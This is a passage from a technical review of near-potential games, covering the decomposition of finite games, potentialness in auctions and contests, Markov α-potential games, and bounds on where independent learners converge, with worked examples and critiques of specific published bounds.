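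Candogan and colleagues treat a finite one-shot game as a network. Each point is a joint action, and a line connects any two joint actions that differ in one agent's choice. The number on the line is that agent's gain from switching. They prove that every game is the sum of three parts:

- The nonstrategic part contains payoffs that depend only on the other agents' actions, like the dummy terms. It adds nothing to the numbers on the lines.
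- In the potential part, every gain is a difference in one function of the joint action.
- In the harmonic part, the gains from all the possible single deviations at any joint action sum to zero.

Matching pennies is purely harmonic. Whatever the coins show, one agent would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. Harmonic games almost never have a deterministic equilibrium, because at such an equilibrium no agent could gain or lose anything by deviating. But they always have an equilibrium in which every agent picks each of its actions with equal probability.

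In a three-agent example from the same paper, drivers choose between two roads. The driver $s$ loses 2 for each other driver on its road, $d_1$ loses 1 if it shares with $d_2$, and $d_2$ gains 1 if it shares with $d_1$. Apart from dummy terms, these payoffs split as follows:

| Pair | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $d_1$ | each loses 1 by sharing | $s$ loses 1, $d_1$ gains 1 |
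| $s$ and $d_2$ | each loses 1 by sharing | $s$ loses 1, $d_2$ gains 1 |
| $d_1$ and $d_2$ | nothing | $d_1$ loses 1, $d_2$ gains 1 |

The potential part contains what each pair has in common, and the harmonic part contains pure pursuit and avoidance. The potential part is also the closest potential game when distance is the sum of squared differences in the gains.

### The worst-case distance

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, use a different distance, the maximum pairwise difference. This is the largest gap between an agent's gains from the same deviation in two games, over all agents and deviations. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls a game δ-near-potential if some potential game is within δ of it by this measure. Any equilibrium of that potential game is then a δ-Nash equilibrium of the original, since no deviation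 can gain more than δ.

Finding the closest potential game is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. In an example by Candogan and colleagues, two agents each choose A or B:

| Deviation | Gain in the game | Gain in the closest potential game |
|---|---|---|
| second agent switches to B (first plays A) | 6 | 4 |
| first agent switches to B (second plays B) | 4 | 2 |
| second agent switches to A (first plays B) | −8 | −10 |
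| first agent switches to A (second plays A) | 6 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 0 |

The distance is 2, and the table shows why no potential game can be closer. The gains in any potential game sum to zero around the loop, so the four discrepancies must sum to 8, and at least one must be 2 or more.

By this reasoning, the distance from a finite game to the closest potential game is exactly the largest average gain per deviation around any closed loop, of any length. To see that the distance is no larger, suppose that no loop has an average above δ. Fix a reference joint action. For every other joint action, let $\phi$ be the smallest sum of gain plus δ over the deviations on any route from the reference. Going round a loop never lowers this sum, so the minimum exists, and each single deviation changes $\phi$ by an amount within δ of the agent's gain.

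In Shapley's game, where fictitious play cycles, each step in a cycle of six deviations gains 1, so the distance is at least 1. No deviation gains more than 1, so a constant function achieves this distance. By the worst-case measure, no game with gains of at most 1 is farther from a potential game than Shapley's.

### Potentialness in auctions and contests

An average over all deviations gives a milder verdict. Bichler, Legacci and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, define the potentialness of a game as

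$$P=\frac{\|g^{\text{pot}}\|}{\|g^{\text{pot}}\|+\|g^{\text{harm}}\|},$$

where $g^{\text{pot}}$ and $g^{\text{harm}}$ list the gains from all single deviations in the potential and harmonic parts, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares. Potentialness is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic game. It doesn't change if all payoffs are multiplied by the same number, whereas the worst-case distance does.

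For Shapley's game, the potential part pays both agents 1/6 when either of them wins and −1/3 otherwise. The harmonic part is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of ½. Their lengths are $\sqrt3$ and 3, respectively, so the potentialness is about 0.37, even though the worst-case distance is at its maximum.

Bichler and colleagues calculated potentialness for several auctions and contests, after restricting the bids to a finite grid. Let $v_i$ be bidder $i$'s value for the prize, $a_i$ its bid, and $x_i$ its chance of winning, which is 1 for the highest bid and ½ for each bidder in a two-way tie. With two bidders, the payoffs are:

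| Game | Payoff to bidder $i$ against bidder $j$ |
|---|---|
| first-price auction | $x_i(v_i-a_i)$ |
| second-price auction | $x_i(v_i-a_j)$ |
| all-pay auction | $x_iv_i-a_i$ |
| war of attrition | $x_iv_i-\min(a_i,a_j)$ |
| Tullock contest | $v_i\,a_i/(a_i+a_j)-a_i$ |

Potentialness is very low for the all-pay auction and much higher for Tullock contests and first- and second-price auctions. Refining the grid of bids hardly changed it. In the simulations, agents learned by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential of its payoff. They converged in every game except the all-pay auction, which has no deterministic equilibrium.

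Bichler and colleagues also found that first- and second-price auctions have the same harmonic part, because their payoffs differ by a potential game. The first-price payoff minus the second-price payoff equals the highest bid among the others, which is a dummy term, minus the highest bid overall, which is common to everyone. With two bidders, the payoffs of the all-pay auction and the war of attrition differ by the same expression. In both pairs, the conflict comes from the rule for who wins, and the payment rule changes only the potential part.

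Private information makes these games more like potential games. When each bidder knew only its own randomly drawn value, potentialness rose with the number of possible values. The all-pay auction with two or four possible values had a deterministic equilibrium, which learners can find.

The paper also generated a million random games for each of several game sizes (numbers of agents and actions). Learners rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and usually converged above 0.6. Average potentialness fell as the games got larger. These patterns come from simulations, and games with similar potentialness differed considerably in how often learning succeeded. When Bichler and colleagues reweighted the two parts of each auction, learning started to work above a threshold that differed between auctions.

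The calculation also needs the whole payoff table. With $n$ agents and $m$ actions each, the matrix that extracts the potential part has on the order of $n^2m^{2n+2}$ entries, or about 156 million for four agents with five actions each. A Markov game has infinitely many policies, so its payoffs can't be listed in a finite table.

### The smallest worst-case error in a Markov game

The worst-case distance does extend to Markov games. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo and colleagues replace payoffs with values and joint actions with joint policies. For any function $\Psi$ of the start state and the joint policy, they measure the largest error that it makes on any one-agent change of policy. The number α is the smallest such error that any function can achieve:

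$$\alpha=\min_{\Psi}\;\max_{s,\,i,\,\pi_i,\,\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}\Big|\big[\Psi(s,\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Psi(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big]-\big[V_i(s,\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big]\Big|.$$

A function that achieves it is an α-potential function, and the game is a Markov α-potential game.

A best function exists if the candidates are suitably restricted. In a one-shot game a candidate is a finite list of numbers, but here it assigns a number to each of infinitely many policies, so a sequence of ever better functions might have no limit. Guo and colleagues prevent this by considering only functions that stay within a fixed bound and share a common limit on how fast they can change when the policies change. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, any sequence of such functions has a subsequence that converges uniformly. The worst-case error varies continuously with the function, so if the errors along the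 sequence approach the smallest possible value, the limit of the subsequence attains it. Therefore, if α = 0, the game has an exact potential, not just functions that come arbitrarily close to being one.

Maximising an α-potential function $\Phi$ gives an α-Nash equilibrium, and the proof takes one line. Suppose that $\pi^*$ maximises $\Phi$ and that agent $i$ deviates to $\pi_i$. Then

$$V_i(s,\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})-V_i(s,\pi^*)\;\le\;\Phi(s,\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})-\Phi(s,\pi^*)+\alpha\;\le\;\alpha.$$

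If $\pi^*$ only comes within ε of the maximum, a player can gain at most α + ε by deviating. The same argument works for any function with a known error $\bar\alpha$, even if it isn't the best one, and maximizing that function gives an $\bar\alpha$-Nash equilibrium.

Maximising $\Phi$ is easiest when it is the discounted sum of a number $\phi(s,a)$ that depends on the state and joint action. It is then an ordinary one-agent problem in which a single decision-maker picks everyone's actions, and it has a deterministic solution that is optimal from every start state. This is the dual problem that Mguni proposed for finding exact equilibria. Fardno and Zahedi's counterexample showed that its solution need not be an equilibrium, but the error of $\Phi$ limits how far the solution can be from an equilibrium.

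### Loops as a lower bound

The loop argument for one-shot games carries over. If the gains around a loop of $K$ policy changes sum to $L$, the changes in $\Psi$ sum to zero, so at least one change in value differs from the change in $\Psi$ by $|L|/K$ or more. For any loop of four deviations,

$$\alpha\ge\frac{|L|}{4}.$$

In the two-state prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0.9, the gains sum to 27, so α is at least 6.75. Values in this game lie between −30 and 0. If the state is wrong 10% of the time, the sum falls to about 14.7 and the bound to about 3.7.

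Taking the discounted number of defectors as $\Psi$ gives an upper bound on α. An agent's value differs from $\Psi$ by the discounted dummy terms, which the agent can change by at most 3 in each round after the first. The error is therefore at most 27, and α lies between 6.75 and 27. This error limits how far the policies that maximise $\Psi$ can be from equilibrium, but the actual gap may be much smaller. In this game, $\Psi$ is maximised when both agents always defect, which is an exact equilibrium.

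Repeated matching pennies has the largest possible α for rewards between −1 and 1. Its loop sums to $8/(1-\gamma)$, so α is at least $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the most that any value can change.

The fishing boats that keep their own catches are much closer to a potential game. Suppose the first boat switches between never fishing lightly and doing so 76% of the time, and the second switches between 76% and always. At γ = 0.9 the loop sums to about 0.52, so α is at least 0.13. The average of the two boats' values serves well as $\Psi$. Boat 1's value differs from it by

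$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{q-p}{1-0.9\,pq},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are again the probabilities of fishing lightly. Neither boat can change this difference by more than 0.76. The game has no exact potential, but α is below 0.76 while a single deviation can change a boat's value by 17.

### A linear program with infinitely many constraints

Guo and colleagues estimate α numerically by searching only among discounted sums of some $\phi(s,a)$. Let $x$ stand for a state together with a joint action, and let $\nu_s(x,\pi)$ be the expected discounted number of times that this pair occurs when play starts in $s$. The task is to choose $\phi$ and the smallest number $y$ such that

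$$\Big|\sum_{x}\big[\nu_s(x,\pi')-\nu_s(x,\pi)\big]\,\big(\phi(x)-r_i(x)\big)\Big|\le y$$

for every start state $s$, every agent $i$ and every two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that differ only in that agent's part. The visit counts depend on the policies but not on $\phi$, so each condition is linear in the unknowns. For the two-state prisoner's dilemma there are only nine unknowns, the eight entries of $\phi$ and $y$ itself. But there is one condition for every combination of policies, and therefore infinitely many.

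The algorithm draws joint policies at random, checks the conditions for them, and corrects $\phi$ and $y$ with a penalty that grows over time. With probability 1 it eventually reaches a solution. Because the search considers only potential functions that are discounted sums, an exact solution may overestimate α but cannot underestimate it. A finite run can underestimate α because it leaves most of the conditions unchecked.

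One of the paper's examples seems to have this problem. Eight agents choose among facilities A, B, C and D, and each earns the facility's weight (1, 2, 4 or 6) times the number of agents there. A facility with more than four agents becomes congested, which reduces each agent's reward there by 100 per step until at most two use it. The estimate of α converged to zero, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the game may have an exact potential for some parameters.

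A loop like the one for the earlier facility game rules this out. Four agents always choose A and two always choose D. The seventh switches between always choosing A, which congests it, and always choosing C. The eighth switches between always choosing B and choosing B until A is congested, then D. The seventh agent's two switches cancel. The eighth gains nothing from its switch while A is normal, but gains $3\times6-2=16$ per step once A is congested. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the loop sums to $99\times16=1584$, so α is at least $1584/4=396$. Random policies rarely respond so specifically to one facility's state, which may be why the algorithm missed this loop.

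### An error that shrinks with the policy change

An error of at most α says little about small policy changes. A function can match every change in value to within 0.01 and still have ripples that slope the wrong way, and gradient learners move in small steps. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, therefore define a Markov near-potential function, whose error has to shrink with the size of the change:

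$$\Big|\big[\Phi(s,\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big]-\big[V_i(s,\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big]\Big|\le\kappa\,\|\pi_i'-\pi_i\|.$$

Here $\|\pi_i'-\pi_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences in the agent's action probabilities. Dividing by the size of a very small policy change shows that the gradients of $\Phi$ and of the agent's value differ by at most κ.

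A small κ implies a small α. In one state, the largest possible distance between two policies is $\sqrt2$, when one always takes one action and the other always takes another. Over $|S|$ states the distance is at most $\sqrt{2|S|}$, so

$$\alpha\le\kappa\sqrt{2|S|}.$$

This conversion can give a very loose bound on α. For the boats that keep their own catches, the average of the two values has κ ≈ 3.5, because its slope is least accurate when both boats almost always fish lightly. With two states, the formula gives α ≤ 7.1, about nine times the 0.76 found directly.

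Maheshwari and colleagues show that every finite Markov game has a near-potential function by taking $\Phi=0$, for which they give $\kappa=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. This constant is too small in some games. In a one-shot game ($\gamma=0$) where an agent's two actions give rewards of 1 and −1, switching actions changes its payoff by 2 and moves its policy a distance of $\sqrt2$, so $\kappa$ must be at least $\sqrt2$, but the formula gives 1. Multiplying the constant by $\sqrt{A}$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions any agent has, fixes the proof.

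### Bounds for teams and for congestion

Guo and colleagues also derive bounds on α from the structure of a game. In a perturbed team game, every agent receives a common reward plus a personal term of size at most $b$. (The paper writes κ for this size, which has nothing to do with the κ of a near-potential function.) Using the discounted common reward as $\Psi$, they prove

$$\alpha\le\frac{2b}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

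The paper's bound is useful only if it is smaller than the trivial bound obtained from a constant function. If the common reward is at most 1 in size, every value is at most $(1+b)/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so a constant function has an error of at most $2(1+b)/(1-\gamma)$. The paper's bound is smaller only if $b<(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.053 at $\gamma=0.95$. For the same $\gamma$ and $b=0.1$, the paper's bound is 80 and the trivial bound is 44.

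A better bound follows from a step in the paper's own proof. An agent's value differs from $\Psi$ by the discounted sum of its personal terms, which is at most $b/(1-\gamma)$ in size. A deviation can therefore change the difference by at most twice that:

$$\alpha\le\frac{2b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $b=0.1$ and γ = 0.95, this bound is 4. It is always below the trivial bound, and no bound that depends only on $b$ and γ can be tighter, because repeated matching pennies with stakes of $b$ and no common reward attains it. It also helps explain why the paper's numerical estimates of α rose much more slowly with the discount factor than its formula did.

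Even the better bound can be loose for a particular game. The game in which boats keep their own catches can be written as a team game, where every boat receives the average catch, plus personal terms of at most ½. At γ = 0.9, the paper's bound for this game is 100 and the better bound is 10, while the value found directly is 0.76.

The second class consists of Markov congestion games, in which each state is a congestion game and the next state depends on the share of agents using each resource. If shifting these shares changes each transition probability by at most ζ times the size of the shift, then

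$$\alpha\le\frac{2\zeta\gamma\,|S|\,|E|\,\Psi_{\max}}{N(1-\gamma)},$$

with $N$ agents, $|E|$ resources and $\Psi_{\max}$ the largest discounted sum of stage potentials. The bound falls as $1/N$ because a single agent can shift the shares only by about $1/N$.

The bound on α and the payoffs in the model both carry a factor of $1/N$, so as the population grows, α need not become small relative to what the agents can gain or lose. If each use of a resource gives about the same payoff however many agents share it, the formula is tighter than the trivial bound only when $2\zeta\gamma|S||E|<1-\gamma$, whatever the number of agents. With two states, four resources and γ = 0.95, ζ would have to be below about 0.003.

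### Every game qualifies

A constant function has a finite error in any game with bounded values. Every finite Markov game is therefore a Markov α-potential game for some α, and a theorem about "Markov α-potential games" excludes no finite game. Guo and colleagues present this generality as a strength of the framework. But it means that the label itself carries no information, and everything depends on how large α is compared with the values. The examples at γ = 0.9 cover a wide range:

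| Game | α is at least | α is at most | Span of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeated matching pennies | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| two-state prisoner's dilemma | 6.75 | 27 | 30 |
| boats that keep their own catches | 0.13 | 0.76 | 20 |
| boats that pool 99% of the catch | 0.0013 | 0.0076 | 20 |

For matching pennies, the best α-potential function is a constant, so every joint policy is an α-Nash equilibrium. For the boats that pool 99%, maximising the shared value gives policies where no boat can gain more than 0.0076 by changing its policy alone.

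### Continuous time

Researchers have also applied this idea to differential games, in which agents control a state that changes continuously, often with random noise. *On the Upper Bound of Near Potential Differential Games* (2023) measures how far a linear-quadratic differential game is from one with an exact potential, and bounds how much the two games' trajectories can differ.

In *An α-Potential Game Framework for N-Player Dynamic Games*, Guo and colleagues give a formula that needs no search. They build $\Phi$ by adding up the agents' gradients along a straight line from a reference policy, just as for an exact potential. If the mixed second derivatives of the agents' values disagree, the result is still an α-potential function, with

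$$\alpha\le4\,\sup\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial^2V_i}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}-\frac{\partial^2V_j}{\partial a_j\,\partial a_i}\right|,$$

where the supremum covers all agents, all joint policies and all allowed directions of change. The best possible α is hard to compute in continuous time, and it is unclear which set of functions to search. This version of the framework therefore calls a game α-potential for any α that works, and not only for the smallest.

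Hao and Shi (2026), in *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, state the bound with 2 in place of 4, or 1 if the agents' policy sets include zero. In matching pennies, if $x$ and $y$ are each agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, the payoffs are $xy$ and $-xy$. Their mixed derivatives differ by 2, so the constants 4, 2 and 1 give upper bounds on α of 8, 4 and 2. The loop of four deviations shows that α is at least 2, so the last bound is exact.

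For large populations, Guo and colleagues find that α falls as $1/N$ when each agent's cost is a function of the overall distribution of states and actions, plus perhaps a private cost of its own action. The cost functions can differ between agents. The rate is $1/N$ because each mixed derivative is of order $1/N^2$ and the sum has $N$ terms.

The rate fails if an agent's own action interacts directly with the crowd and agents have different preferences. Suppose each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1, and $m$ is the share that chooses 1. Half the agents get $m$ for choosing 1, the other half get $-m$, and all agents get 0 for choosing 0. Starting from everyone choosing 0, the first half switch to 1 one by one, then the second half do, and then both halves switch back in the same order. The gains over these $2N$ deviations sum to $-N/2$, so α is at least ¼ however large the population is.

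Hao and Shi apply the framework to linear-quadratic games in which the noise also depends on the state and the controls. Costs in such games can grow without limit, so a constant function may have no finite error, and their explicit bound on α assumes a limit on the size of the controls. They minimise $\Phi$ by extending the state to include its sensitivity to the agents' controls, which turns the task into a standard one-agent control problem. Because the solution depends on this enlarged state, their approximate equilibrium consists of open-loop controls, which are plans that depend on the noise so far, rather than policies that react only to the original state's current value.

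## Where do learners end up when the potential is approximate?

Policies that maximise an α-potential function form an α-Nash equilibrium, but independent learners follow their own rewards instead. When one learner changes its policy, its gain can differ from the change in the function by up to α. The function keeps rising while the gains are larger than α but can fall once they are smaller, so this kind of proof shows only that the learners reach a region of approximate equilibria.

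The argument is simplest when agents change their policies one at a time. Suppose an agent switches only if it gains more than some threshold $g > \alpha$. Every switch then raises the α-potential function $\Phi$ by more than $g-\alpha$. If $\Phi$ varies by at most $C$ over all policies, there can be at most $C/(g-\alpha)$ switches. When the switching stops, no agent can gain more than $g$ by changing its policy alone.

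A threshold below α would not guarantee that agents stop switching. In a single round of matching pennies, α is 2 and some agent can always gain exactly 2 by switching, so agents with a threshold below 2 never stop.

### Taking turns

Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, apply this argument to games in which the agents must also keep certain discounted costs, such as total fuel use, below fixed limits. The agents start with policies that respect the limits and repeat three steps:

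1. Each agent runs a single-agent learning algorithm to find a near-best reply within the limits, while the others keep their policies fixed.
2. Each agent simulates its old and new policies to estimate how much it would gain by switching.
3. The agent with the largest estimated gain switches if that gain is above ε/2. Otherwise the process stops.

Each of the two estimated values can be off by ε/8, so an estimated gain above ε/2 means a real gain above ε/4. Each switch therefore raises $\Phi$ by more than ε/4 − α, which is sure to be positive only if ε is larger than 4α. With $n$ agents and rewards between −1 and 1, the process stops within

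$$\frac{4n\left(\alpha+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\right)}{\varepsilon-4\alpha}$$

rounds, and with high probability the final policies are an ε-Nash equilibrium.

For the two boats that pool 99% of their catch, α is at most 0.0076 tonnes, so they can aim for any ε above about 0.03 tonnes. With ε = 0.1 tonnes and γ = 0.9, the bound is just under 6,900 rounds. But the boats need at most two switches, because once one boat has switched to always fishing hard or always fishing lightly, the other does best to match it.

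The method assumes that each agent can keep every cost strictly below its limit, whatever the others do. A limit on the number of seasons with an empty lake would violate this assumption, because one boat can empty the lake by itself. The other agents also have to keep their policies fixed while one agent learns, and someone has to compare the agents' gains. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) proposes a policy gradient method without such coordination, but for games with an exact potential.

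### When all agents move at once

Guo and colleagues analyse agents that all update at every step, and assume that the agents know their Q-values exactly. In every state, each agent adds η times its Q-values to its action probabilities, then moves to the nearest valid probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient also weights each state by how often it comes up, which slows learning in rarely visited states.

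When $N$ agents move together, their errors add up. The joint change in $\Phi$ is the sum of $N$ changes by one agent each and a correction for each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, because one agent's move alters the effect of another's. A one-agent change has an error of at most α. A pair's correction is the difference between two one-agent changes, so its error is at most 2α. The total is at most

$$N\alpha+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\cdot2\alpha=N^2\alpha.$$

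With a small enough η, each step raises $\Phi$ in proportion to the squared length of the update, minus at most $N^2\alpha$. Since $\Phi$ can rise by at most $C$ in total, the squared lengths over $T$ steps add up to at most a multiple of $C+N^2\alpha T$. An agent that makes only a short update can't gain much by deviating, so this limits the Nash regret, the average over steps of the largest gain available to any one agent. Apart from a constant factor, it is at most

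$$\frac{D^2\sqrt{NA}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\sqrt{\frac{C}{T}+N^2\alpha},$$

where $A$ is the largest number of actions of any agent and $D$ is the mismatch coefficient or the number of states, whichever is smaller.

The term $C/T$ vanishes as learning continues, but $N^2\alpha$ does not. For two agents with two actions each, γ = 0.9, $D=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound tends to

$$\frac{\sqrt4}{0.1^3}\,\sqrt{4\alpha}=4000\sqrt\alpha.$$

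Values in such a game span 10, so with a constant factor of 1 the bound is informative only if α is below about $6\times10^{-6}$. The factor in the proof is about 17, which lowers the limit to about $2\times10^{-8}$. The same theorem also gives a bound with a fourth root in place of the square root. It depends less on the discount factor, but in this example it tends to about $500\,\alpha^{1/4}$, so α must be below about $1.6\times10^{-7}$ even with a constant factor of 1.

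The floor is so high because the proof allows for a loss of $N^2\alpha$ at each step, regardless of the step size. In this example the theorem requires η to be about $3\times10^{-6}$. A step that small can change the agents' values only slightly, but the proof still allows for a loss of the full 4α.

The boats that keep their own catches show how far the bound can be from what learners do. If we divide their rewards by 3 to fit between 0 and 1, α is at least 0.043 and the floor is more than 100 times the span of the values. The floor would fall below that span only if the boats pooled all but about 0.006% of the catch.

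Yet gradient learners in this game almost always reach an exact equilibrium, even without pooling. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the two boats fish lightly on a stocked lake. Apart from a positive factor that is the same for both boats, small steps follow

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2.7q-1,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=2.7p-1.$$

This is the gradient of $2.7pq-p-q$, which is an ordinal potential for the game, so the boats climb it together. Both end up always fishing lightly if $p+q$ starts above 20/27 (about 0.74), and always fishing hard if it starts below that. The largest possible gain falls to zero in both cases, so the floor comes from the proof, not the game.

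### Updating one agent in one state

Guo and colleagues' second method is sequential maximum improvement. At each step, a coordinator finds the agent and state where changing the action probabilities would help most, and only that agent updates its policy, only in that state. The new policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's Q-value and τ is a constant. The Q-values include a small bonus for randomising, which ensures a single best reply and makes the projection unnecessary.

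Only one agent moves at a time, so a step can lower the potential by at most α plus a term for the bonus, instead of the $N^2\alpha$ possible with simultaneous updates. When α is small, the floor grows with the number of agents as $N^{3/4}$. For simultaneous updates, it grows as $N$ in the fourth-root bound and as $N^{3/2}$ in the square-root bound. With 16 agents, these factors are 8, 16 and 64, respectively.

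For two agents, coordination doesn't improve the bound. In the example above, the floor of the sequential method is about $520\,\alpha^{1/4}$, so α has to be below about $1.4\times10^{-7}$ for the floor to drop below 10. Step counts are also hard to compare, because with eight agents and 16 states, the sequential method needs 128 steps to update every agent in every state once, while the gradient method needs one.

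### What the simulations found

Guo and colleagues tested both methods in two games with γ = 0.99. The agents estimated their Q-values from small batches of 20-step episodes. At this γ, the first 20 steps carry only about 18% of the total discounted weight, so the agents were in effect learning for a much shorter horizon than the theory assumes.

One game was the congestion game with eight agents and four facilities, where α is at least 396. If the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the values span 100, but the square-root bound is in the tens of millions. The agents' policies still settled, even though the gradient method used a step size of 0.01 and the theorem behind that bound allows at most about $4\times10^{-11}$.

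When only facility D was congested, two agents chose D and four chose C, the next most rewarding facility. C becomes congested with more than four agents. Whether this is close to an equilibrium depends on who receives the penalty of 100, which the paper's description leaves unclear. If it applies only to agents at D, each of the two agents there gets 2 × 6 − 100 = −88 and would do better anywhere else, since D recovers if they leave. If it applies to everyone while D is congested, as in the experiment by Leonardos and colleagues, going to D makes sense.

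The other game had 16 agents who voted on a project. Everyone got 1 if at least half approved. Each agent also had a cost of approving, and preferred to approve when excitement about the project was high and disapprove when it was low. The votes determined the next level of excitement. When excitement was high, almost all agents learned to approve. This fits the payoffs, because approving in that state has a net benefit for every agent except the sixteenth, whose cost (0.106) is larger than its benefit (0.0625).

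The game is meant to be a team game with a perturbation of size 0.1, but the formula for the personal preferences contains a factor of 10, so the first agent's preference is worth up to 1, as much as the common reward. The game in which the agents learned successfully was therefore much further from a team game than intended.

The paper measures convergence by the average distance between the agents' current policies and their final ones. That distance is always zero at the end of a run, even if the policies are still cycling, so it shows convergence only if it stays small for a long time beforehand. A separate experiment with a perturbed team game did measure Nash regret, over ten random starts. As the discount factor rose, the regret grew far less than the fourth-root bound allows. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose, which could restrict the bounds to games with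 a small α.

### An error that shrinks with the step

The near-potential function of Maheshwari and colleagues suits small steps better, because its error is at most κ times the size of the policy change. They use it to study a decentralised actor-critic method. Each agent updates a table of Q-values (the critic) from its own rewards and moves its policy (the actor) a little towards the action with the highest current Q-value. It also picks a random action with a small probability θ.

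The critic learns much faster than the actor. For example, if their step sizes after $k$ visits to a state are $k^{-0.6}$ and $k^{-0.9}$, the actor's step is about 63 times smaller after a million visits. The other agents' policies then barely change while the critic learns, so its estimates stay close to the true Q-values.

The step size now cancels out of the argument. Suppose agent $i$ moves towards its best actions, and let $g_i$ be the gain that its gradient predicts for going all the way. A small fraction of this move raises $V_i$ by that fraction of $g_i$, and the error in $\Phi$ is at most the same fraction of $\kappa\sqrt{2|S|}$, since no two policies are further apart than $\sqrt{2|S|}$. Leaving aside exploration and differences in how often states come up, $\Phi$ rises whenever

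$$\sum_i g_i>N\kappa\sqrt{2|S|}.$$

For the boats that pool 99% of the catch, κ is about 0.035 if $\Phi$ is the average of their values. Only the stocked lake matters for their choices, so the right-hand side is about 0.1 tonnes. The real gain from a deviation can be up to ten times what the gradient predicts, so the learners make progress until neither boat can gain more than about 1 tonne. For the same game, the square-root bound from the α-potential analysis is about 250 tonnes or more, although no boat's value exceeds 20 tonnes.

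After reaching this region, the learners may leave it again, because $\Phi$ can fall inside it. Once they are outside, $\Phi$ rises until they return. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the policies converge to a level set containing every policy whose $\Phi$ is at least as high as the lowest value of $\Phi$ in the region.

This set can be large. For the boats that pool the whole catch, κ is zero and the region contains only the three equilibria, whose lowest potential is about 2.9. The potential is at least that high whenever both boats fish lightly more than 19% of the time, or both less than 19%. These conditions cover about 69% of all pairs of policies, many of them far from equilibrium.

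A second theorem gives a much more precise result if the game has finitely many equilibria and κ and θ are small. The region then consists of separate patches, one around each equilibrium. To get from one patch to another, the learners have to pass through policies where $\Phi$ rises by at least some fixed amount. If κ is small enough, this rise is larger than any fall in $\Phi$ inside a patch, so the learners can change patches only finitely many times and end up near a single equilibrium. How small κ has to be depends on the distances between the equilibria and on how much $\Phi$ rises between them, so the threshold is hard to calculate without already knowing the equilibria.

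Maheshwari and colleagues tested the method on four travellers who repeatedly chose between two links. The most any traveller could gain by changing strategy grew with the exploration rate θ and with the size of a perturbation to the game. This matches the theory, in which a larger error leaves the learners further from equilibrium, but the game is very small.

### Learning from one cost at a time

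The actor-critic result holds only in the limit of infinite learning time. Etesami gives convergence rates for agents that observe the state, their own action and one cost per step, and that immediately update their policy in the current state.

The agent uses a single cost to compute an estimate for each of its actions. It divides the cost by the probability of the action it took, assigns the result to that action and zero to the others, and then subtracts the original cost from every estimate. For example, if it took an action with probability 0.1 and the cost was 0.5, the estimate is 4.5 for that action and −0.5 for each of the others. These estimates are very noisy, so the agent keeps every action's probability above a minimum.

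A single cost also does not reflect how the action affects later costs. If no agent can shift the probabilities of the next state by more than $\delta_P$, this omitted effect is at most $\gamma\delta_P/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.09 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta_P = 0.01$. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when each agent has little influence on the state.

Etesami reduces the loss per update from $N^2\alpha$ to $N\alpha$, or from 256α to 16α for 16 agents. The proof changes the agents' policies one at a time, so it uses $\Phi$ only $N$ times, and it bounds the interactions between agents through their values instead. But $N\alpha$ does not shrink with the step size, and in the fully online setting the final bound multiplies α by another factor because the agents' estimates lag behind the changing policies.

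This amplification disappears if $\Phi$ is the discounted sum of $\phi(s,a)$ and the agents can estimate how their actions affect that sum instead of how they affect their own costs. In effect, they then play a nearby game in which they all have the same cost $\phi$. That game has an exact potential, and an equilibrium of it is an α-Nash equilibrium of the real game, so the error α enters only once.

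Etesami shows how agents can make such estimates from their own costs in congestion games where each resource has its own state. For example, several owners might run jobs on the same set of machines, with each owner seeing only its own delays. The remaining error vanishes as the agents' influence on the machines' states goes to zero. In that limit the transitions no longer depend on the agents' actions, so the stage potentials guarantee an exact potential for the whole game.

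### Agents that see only signals

Approximate potentials also arise when agents can't see the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour study agents who each have their own state and receive noisy signals about it. The best policy may depend on everything an agent has seen and done, which is too much to store, so each agent bases its actions on its last $m$ signals and the actions between them.

The proof replaces the real game with a simpler one whose states are these windows of memory. The replacement has an approximate potential with an error of at most

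$$8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and ρ measures how quickly old information becomes irrelevant. More precisely, if two agents start with different beliefs about the state and then take the same action and see the same signal, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by at least the fraction ρ.

Unlike the agents in the other settings, these agents can reduce the error by remembering more, but the cost grows quickly. With 20 steps, ρ = 0.5, two actions and two signals:

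| Signals remembered | Error in the potential (values span 20) | Windows each agent must learn about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 | 524,288 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 536,870,912 |

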